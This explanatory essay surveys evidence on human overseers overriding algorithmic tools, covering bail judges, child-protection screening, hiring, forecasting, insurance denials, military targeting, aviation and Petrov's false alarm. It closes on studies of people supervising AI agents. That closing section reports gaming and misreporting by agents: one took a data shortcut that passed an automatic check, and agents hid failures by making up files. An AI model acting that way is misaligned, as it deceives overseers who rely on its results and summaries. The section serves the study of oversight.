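Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. Judges released 54 percent of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. These figures count defendants who could not pay bail as detained.

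Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit a new offence, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. The algorithm would also have released 80 people. Seventy of them are people the judge released, including 9 of the 12 who misbehaved, and the other ten are people she jailed. If all ten would have behaved well, the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 9 in 80, or 11 percent. If none would have, it would have been 19 in 80, or 24 percent. The judge's records don't show how the ten would have behaved if released, so she may have done better or worse than the algorithm.

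The uncertainty is just as wide in the real data. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent under the two extreme assumptions. They also could not simply use released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with the same scores would have behaved. A judge who jails some people with a score of 3 and releases others presumably sees a difference between them, and if she is right, the released ones are safer.

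### How the judges' rota fills the gap

The court sat day and night, with about 60 judges taking turns. A defendant's judge depended on when police arrested him, and among people arrested in the same kind of shift and the same period, the assignment was close to random. Each judge therefore faced much the same mix of defendants.

If a judge releases everybody with a score below some cut-off, researchers can see how all such defendants behave when free, including the kind her colleagues would have jailed. Few judges release everybody, but many come close. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants she released, and extended a fitted line to 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. The standard error was 1.0, so the true figure is probably within two points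 of that. Among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8 percent. Repeating the exercise at different cut-offs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70 percent to 100 percent.

The line is least reliable in its last stretch, where there may be few judges or none. A curved line gave an estimate of 13.5 percent for the whole population instead of 14.7. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the most extreme possible values for everyone beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the main finding does not depend much on how they drew the line.

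### Separating skill from leniency

A judge can override the algorithm because she ranks defendants differently, or because she accepts its ranking but wants to release more people, or fewer. A strict judge will usually have less misconduct among those she releases, whatever her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 70 percent of defendants, the comparison is with the 70 percent whom the algorithm scores as safest. In symbols, for judge *j*:

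effect of discretion = judge *j*'s misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at judge *j*'s release rate

Three invented judges show why this matters.

| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Algorithm's misconduct at that release rate | Effect of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 13% | 10% | +3 points |

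Judge B has the highest misconduct rate, but only because she releases more people. Judge C has a lower rate than B, yet she is the only one of the three whose choice of defendants is worse than the algorithm's. Real judges' release rates varied this much, from about 70 percent to over 95 percent.

### What the overrides did

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. About 69 percent did no better than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The 2.4 points and the 69 percent come from the 2023 working paper. The 90 and 10 percent appear both there and in the published version, whose abstract describes "most" judges as no better than random.

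The last of these figures is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be around 40 percent or close to 100. The figures also describe the judges as a group, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too noisy to show how good each was. Still, a judge who was one point above the algorithm in her first batch of cases was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in later ones, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

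About 15.9 percent of released defendants committed misconduct, more than the 14.7 percent expected if the court had released everyone. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, these estimates imply that the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 percent if released. The true rate could easily be anything up to 20 percent, but the estimate is no evidence that the judges were jailing the riskiest people. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the court could have released everybody and had a lower misconduct rate. The number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

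The algorithm that beat most of these judges was a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent.

### What the better judges knew

Judges' skill had no clear relation to how often they overrode the tool, so a court that wanted to keep only the useful overrides could not have used frequency to identify the better judges. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree also had no clear relation to skill. The only characteristic that stood out was having been a police officer, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

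To explain the difference, the researchers divided the judges into those who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. The two groups handled the facts in the tool's formula in much the same way. For example, both were harsher towards people on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, and estimated that the two groups would have had almost the same misconduct rates if the judges had followed their predicted habits. In reality the better judges did better than this estimate and the weaker ones did worse, so the difference probably came from private information.

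Much of that information is on record. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a pretrial officer's report, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included information that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any aggravating factors the officer had noted. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither was a good predictor of risk. They also gave less weight than the better judges to the officer's aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

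They also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not clearly fall, so the extra caution seems to have kept people in jail for little benefit.

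Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey. The better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker ones reported giving more weight to demographics, especially race.

Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from more accurate prediction. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set cash bail. If a judge lowers a defendant's risk by getting him into treatment, that is still a reason to keep her, but a court that copied only her release decisions would lose part of the benefit.

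### Do judges pursue only the legal aim?

The method assumes that judges pursue only the aims the law allows. In this city, they could detain people only to prevent missed court dates and new offences, and officials had told them not to consider anything else. If a judge released risky parents so that they could look after their children, the method would count her as bad at predicting risk when she actually had a different aim.

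Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges only appeared to do worse than the algorithm because they had different goals. To allow for judges who care more about violence than missed appointments, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. To allow for judges who are deliberately more lenient toward certain groups, they looked separately at defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In each group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

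These checks cover only what the court records, so they would not detect a judge who was lenient towards people caring for a sick relative. She would still be failing at the task the law gave her, though a reader who shares her values may not see her overrides as mistakes.

A more cautious estimate comes from New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's finding that at least 20 percent of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it does not contradict the much higher figure from the mid-Atlantic city.

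### A randomised trial and a parole study

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. Randomisation removes part of the missing-outcome problem, as an invented example with two randomly formed groups of 100 defendants shows. Without the score, the judge releases 80 people, of whom 12 misbehave and 68 do not. With it, she releases 80, of whom 10 misbehave and 70 do not. Her errors are the released people who misbehaved plus the detained people who would have behaved if released. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but if *N* people in each group would behave if released, she detained *N* − 68 of them without the score and *N* − 70 with it. Her total errors are then *N* − 56 without the score and *N* − 60 with it, so she made four fewer errors with the score, whatever *N* is.

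In the real trial, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. In the later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the score did not significantly improve her accuracy in imposing cash bail, and following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decisions to her.

That last result seems to conflict with the mid-Atlantic findings, but the two studies compared different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations using the county's own thresholds. If those thresholds were too strict, the algorithm would do badly even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of thresholds by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin judge also held live hearings, where she could learn more than a report contained. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) notes that the trial involved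 only one judge. She may have resembled the 10 percent in the mid-Atlantic study.

A study of parole supervision found that reoffending fell when officers overrode a risk tool to supervise people more strictly, while overrides towards leniency had no clear effect. The fall does not by itself show that officers chose the right people, because strict supervision might have reduced reoffending among many parolees, including those they passed over. The result for lenient overrides is more encouraging, because it suggests that officers could spare some people strict supervision without much harm.

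### Recommendations as cover

Judges in Kentucky already received defendants' risk scores. In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off (summarised in *Algorithmic Help*, 2023, from the economic research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. It finds that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases.

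The scores had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright suggested that the recommendation gave them "reputational cover". If a judge releases a man and he then commits a violent crime, she can expect angry headlines, but she can say that she followed the official tool if it recommended release. The current version refers more generally to recommendations changing what judges stand to lose from certain decisions. A recommendation might also show judges where officials want the line drawn, which would affect their decisions even if they did not fear blame.

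Bail judges' behavior around elections suggests that fear of blame plays some part. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges were not using the tool any better when they complied more.

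*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* concerns detention and Albright's study concerns release, but in both cases the decision-maker moved towards the option that was easier to defend. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this mathematically, with a person who treats the recommendation as the default and is penalised for departing from it. Such a judge may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong. Her employer would then see few overrides and might conclude that she agreed with the tool. Showing her the score without a recommendation would remove some of the pressure, but it would also remove the protection from blame that let Kentucky's judges release more people.

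### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Child protection provides the best-known evidence in favour of overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls from people who suspect a child is being abused or neglected, and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have used a tool that turns hundreds of facts from public records into a score from 1 to 20. One part of the tool predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home, and another predicts whether somebody will call about the child again. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

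The county later discovered that some of the scores had been wrong. When the software looked up certain records, the database returned zeros, as if the family had no history of that kind. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a case across the threshold for requiring a supervisor's approval. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, recalculating the scores the tool should have shown and checking whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

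Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A follow-up with more robust statistics, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), again found that staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. They still sent investigators when the score was too low, but they followed the score slightly too often when a supervisor had to approve closing the case.

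This kind of error was probably easier for the workers to spot. Suppose a family's true score is 19, but the screen shows 12 because the software missed an earlier investigation. The worker can see that investigation in the same records, and she has also heard the caller, so she can notice that 12 is too low without knowing how the tool works. A fault that gave wrong scores to families whose records looked ordinary would have been much harder to catch.

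Another possible explanation is that workers ignored the tool and relied on the call and the records. Their decisions would then follow the family's real history and so appear to correct the tool's mistakes. This cannot be the full explanation, because decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool. But workers may have looked at the score only when they were unsure, in which case the scores never misled them about the clear cases and they had little to correct.

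De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured correctness against the recalculated score, not against what happened to the children. Their evidence shows that staff noticed when the tool was malfunctioning, but not whether staff improved on it when it worked as designed, which is what Angelova and colleagues asked about judges.

Both papers on the Allegheny fault cite a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of sentencing in Maryland, where people had made errors in calculating the sentences recommended to judges. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's staff, by contrast, did well where the score was too low.

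### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills studied how a similar tool affected what later happened to children. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they investigated about 30 percent. From November 2020 to March 2022, a trial covering 4,681 children randomized whether a team could see a family's risk score. Workers knew about the trial, and they recorded the score in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

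The tool estimated the chance that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. That chance was less than 0.5 percent for a score of 1 and 48 percent for a score of 20. The tool mostly used the family's earlier contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. Their training stressed that a child with no history must still have an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and that a child with a long history should not have one if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

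Grimon and Mills followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index that combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference in injuries at least this large about 7 percent of the time, and a difference in the index at least this large about 5 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Two findings support a real effect: all six kinds of visit moved in the same direction, and other ways of building the index gave similar results.

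The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, rather than by following the score. They investigated as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate those with high scores. Without the score, investigators found an earlier injury on 6 in every hundred children they visited. When they could see it, they found one on about five more in every hundred. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was far above average without the tool and only slightly above average with it. Notes from the meetings show that teams with the score more often discussed who had custody, the other children in the home and what had recently changed, which may explain their better choices. Perhaps the score saved them from having to piece together the family's history and left more time for the new report.

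The tool did not recommend any action, so a team that chose not to investigate a high-scoring child was not strictly overriding it. The comparison also shows the benefit of giving people a score, not the benefit of adding a human overseer to a scoring system. To measure the latter, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, because state law did not allow the county to try this.

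They made assumptions that favoured this imaginary system. For example, they assumed that if the teams had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have skipped, that child would have been no worse off without a visit. Under these assumptions, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. Still, matching the algorithm under assumptions that favour it is a respectable result. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, without a clear gain in their safety.

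Ranking children by risk may not be the best way to use an algorithm here. Many children with high scores had recently had an investigation, so another might have added little. The tool only estimated how likely a child was to end up in foster care, while the workers could consider whether a visit would help.

### Other child-protection offices

A second randomised trial found a similar result through a different mechanism. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer attention. With the score, the authorities placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

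These supervisors did act on high scores, unlike the teams in Colorado. The stage of the decision may explain the difference. The Colorado teams were choosing whether to investigate a fresh allegation, and the allegation was often enough to decide. A summary of the family's past is more useful for deciding which existing cases need more attention. The measures of success also differed. In Colorado, reports of maltreatment did not clearly fall, and Grimon and Mills concluded that such reports were a poor guide to children's safety.

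Workers may also ignore much of the information in a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Ignoring middling scores makes some sense, since a score of 10 out of 20 hardly changes what anyone should think of a typical family. But when the allegation sounds terrible or trivial, such a score can be informative because it gives a reason to doubt the first impression.

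### Hiring

Companies face the missing-outcome problem because they cannot see how the applicants they reject would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and had introduced a job test. Managers could see the results and hire whom they liked. The researchers could not assess each override separately, so they compared managers with similar applicant pools. Managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires, according to a summary by Angelova and colleagues.

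If managers had mostly been using good private information, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires, or at least no worse ones. Some exceptions may still have been right, such as a rare one made because the manager had worked with the applicant before. But the firms would probably have gained by requiring a stronger reason for each exception.

Frequent overrides were a warning sign among the hiring managers, whereas the frequency of overrides was no guide to skill among the bail judges. The managers may have had more room for favouritism, since they would work alongside the people they chose. They had also met the applicants, and impressions from an interview can feel much more informative than they are.

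### Stock orders and sales forecasts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a tool that decided what to stock. Their overrides lowered profit on average but raised it for products whose sales were growing. A plausible reason is that forecasts based on past sales lag behind rising demand, which merchants can learn about earlier from customers or suppliers. For an established product, past sales already reflect most of the relevant information, so a merchant who overrides the tool is more likely to be following a hunch.

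Sales forecasts are even easier to check, because actual sales are known whether or not anyone changed the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared the software's figures and the forecasters' adjustments with eventual sales for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, and small ones often made the forecast worse. Forecasters who lowered a figure were much more likely to improve it than those who raised one, and they less often moved it in the wrong direction, perhaps because people who work in sales tend to be optimistic.

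The finding about size may arise because a forecaster who cuts a figure by half usually has a reason, such as a lost customer or a cancelled promotion, while a change from 100 to 103 can be made without one. Small adjustments may come from a wish to contribute something, or from reading a pattern into last month's random variation. A company could therefore require a stated reason before any change and refuse changes below a certain size.

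An override can also look harmful because researchers measure the wrong thing. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Van Donselaar and colleagues, in which store managers changed automatic orders partly to allow for the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the ordering system left out. A researcher who looked only at stock levels would count those changes as errors, although they may have saved the shop money.

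### Why some overrides help

Overseers did best where they had a specific, relevant fact that the system did not use. Colorado's teams had the new allegation, Allegheny's staff could see the records that the software had lost, and forecasters had news of a cancelled promotion. Like Meehl's broken leg, these facts gave overseers a reason to depart from the prediction, though a less certain one. The weaker bail judges also had private information, but much of what they relied on predicted little. Simply giving overseers more information may therefore make their decisions worse.

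The break-even rule also requires overrides to be selective when most outputs are correct. A software fault makes selection easy because it creates a group of cases in which the output is wrong and the records show the error. Ordinary bail cases contain no such group. Most defendants behave well after release, and the few who misbehave look much like the rest, so a judge who acts on a weak suspicion will usually be wrong.

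Expertise alone explains less. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most of the doctors' departures from the treatment guidelines in that study had no measurable justification. Yet in a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines, perhaps because they knew more. A doctor treating a relative knows the patient well and will see the result. A bail judge who detains someone never finds out whether she was right, and when she releases someone who offends, a different judge usually handles the new case. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who committed misconduct. Judges would also need to hear about released defendants who did not, because otherwise the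 feedback might only add to the alarming cases that already sway the weaker judges.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simple systems. The bail tool added up points, Colorado's tool used a standard statistical formula, and the companies used job tests and forecasts based on past sales. Such tools leave out much of what people at work can see and hear, so overseers can add information the tools lack. Current AI models can read case notes and listen to calls. If a tool used both the hotline call and the family's history, it would already have the information that gave Colorado's teams their advantage, and the teams would need to know something else to improve on it.

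## Case reports of oversight that failed, succeeded or existed only on paper

Researchers who compare thousands of bail or child protection decisions can show whether overrides helped, but they can rarely tell why a particular overseer missed an error. Accident investigators, and journalists with internal documents, can sometimes find out what the overseer knew, how much time she had and what her employer allowed her to do.

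### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna reviewed claims for certain tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. A system called PXDX compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

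One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that took about 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Former employees said the doctors did not see the files at all, so even if they were free to reject a denial, they had no information that would give them a reason to. Every month Cigna sent them a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

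Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill because Cigna decided that his blood test for vitamin D deficiency was "not medically necessary". The test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then overturned it. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal, so it would hear about few of its mistakes.

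Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said that no patient was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It declined to give further details. Two of its members have since sued it in California over these reviews, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication.

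The documents do not show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors. He may be right about the cost, but a doctor cannot find an error in the list in 1.2 seconds, so the signature adds nothing whether or not the list is correct. This is nominal oversight, in which a review exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change outcomes.

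### Twenty seconds a name

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes how Israeli intelligence officers reviewed bombing targets. Six unnamed officers told the magazine about an AI system called Lavender, which scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

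The officers said that the army approved this about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. The check showed roughly how often the system was wrong, but not which of the remaining names were mistakes. Lavender sometimes marked a man who had the same name as a militant or was using a militant's old phone, and checking that the target was male could not catch either error. If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. One officer described days when commanders shouted for more targets and the army lowered the threshold, and the error rate was probably higher on those days.

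The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of confirmed targets. It also said that it uses no AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

In February 2023, the head of AI at the army's signals intelligence unit presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" (Human Rights Watch, 2024), which is hard to reconcile with the statement about prediction. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or one built on the same technology, but could not document when, where or how much the army used it.

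*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the army is describing how the process was meant to work, while the officers are describing how it worked in practice. Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He adds that the army reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or about 36 an hour, which he thinks was too fast for careful legal review. That rate only weakly supports the officers' account, because they said the lighter checks began later. A former military lawyer who replied to Elliott warned against treating unnamed sources' claims as fact. The 20-second figure therefore rests on the word of a few people, unlike Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which comes from the company's own records.

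Even if the officers' account is accurate, lack of time may not have been the only cause. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, tiredness and pressure to approve large numbers of targets contributed. One officer said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief is a good reason to doubt a soldier's overrides, but a calmer reviewer would still have needed to see the intelligence.

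### Pilots whom Boeing had not told

The pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX had full authority over the aircraft, but they did not know about MCAS, software that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

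In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the MCAS software. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of a report that determined what pilots had to learn, and it was missing from the manuals too. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to the new model without simulator training.

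The pilots could have stopped MCAS by switching off the motor that moved the horizontal part of the tail. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and had landed safely without knowing what was wrong. But Indonesian investigators found that this crew's written report left out some of the most important symptoms. The next crew therefore did not learn about the remedy from their colleagues, and Boeing had not told them about the software.

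The pilots also had little time. A congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the switches. In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight had the same fault and used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail surface back by hand. They turned the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the second crew had gained epistemic access, since they knew much of what the first crew had not, but they still lacked causal power at that speed.

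### Clerks who seldom changed the result

In 2014, Poland's labour offices began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups. The group determined what help the office could offer, and people in the third group could get very little. A clerk interviewed each applicant and entered the answers to 24 questions. The clerk was allowed to change the result, and might have learned something in the interview that no question covered.

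Clerks changed the computer's result in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to a 2019 article by Jędrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch. The explanations included too little time to consider the details, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The fear is understandable, because a clerk who changed a result gave up the kind of protection from blame that official recommendations seem to have given Kentucky's judges.

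The low override rate does not prove that the clerks should have intervened more often. If most of the results were right, clerks following the break-even rule would also have overridden few of them. The rate also leaves out some of the clerks' influence. A clerk who wanted an applicant to get more help could record a vague answer in a more favourable way, and the result would then appear in the statistics as accepted. The government abolished the system in 2019.

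### A driver with almost nothing to do

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, and she could brake at any moment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact if she had been paying attention. A television show was playing on her phone, and she had been looking down for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact.

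The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and could not predict her path, partly because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving.

A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers seldom checked the video recordings of drivers. This driver had covered the same route many times. Given the laboratory evidence on vigilance, Uber should have expected attention to fade in these conditions, even in drivers who weren't using their phones.

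### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The following year a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the companies behind it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, applies the idea to people who use AI agents and describes them as better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

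The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The driver had a brake and enough time to use it, whereas Herbert had no way of knowing that his hiring software was discriminating. She was breaking a company rule by using her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause.

But the NTSB also listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The driver had no say in how many people sat in the car or whether its emergency braking was on. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, but only the driver faced criminal charges. She deserved some of the blame. The larger problem is that the criminal law left out everyone who had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would lead back to those people as well.

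### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received an alarm that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. The computer soon reported four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not launch anything himself, but he had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite alarms.

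Petrov later explained his reasoning to journalists, including the *Washington Post* in 1999. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be enormous, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was also an engineer, and knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellite system into service. The system was designed to detect launches and did not check whether an attack of this size was plausible.

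The nurse's calculation shows how much the small number of missiles could matter. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing so few would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50. Ground radar also detected nothing, but this meant little at first because missiles would not yet have risen above the horizon.

Petrov said afterwards that he had put the chances of a real attack at about even. If the Americans had planned a small first strike against Soviet commanders, the same reasoning would have misled him. But unlike the overseers in the other cases, he knew a specific fact that counted against the alarm, had a few minutes to consider it, and could report his conclusion to people who would act on it.

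### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a system that turns a user's goal into a plan and carries it out, for example by running code or editing files. The user is often also its overseer. Passi and Singh studied this oversight in a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

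Checking the steps that AI agents took can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. To check how the agents reached their answer, a user would have to read the 90 messages they exchanged, which contained 7,230 words. Agents can also hide their failures, for instance by making up a file they could not find, so a user cannot safely rely on an agent's own summary.

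Passi and Singh argue that users need knowledge, observation and control to intervene effectively, a list that overlaps with the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Passi and Singh also found that makers of agents tend to provide controls, such as a pause button, but neglect the other two, and a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because users who have to approve one step after another stop reading the steps, and users who leave the work to the agent lose the skill to judge it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of these summaries.

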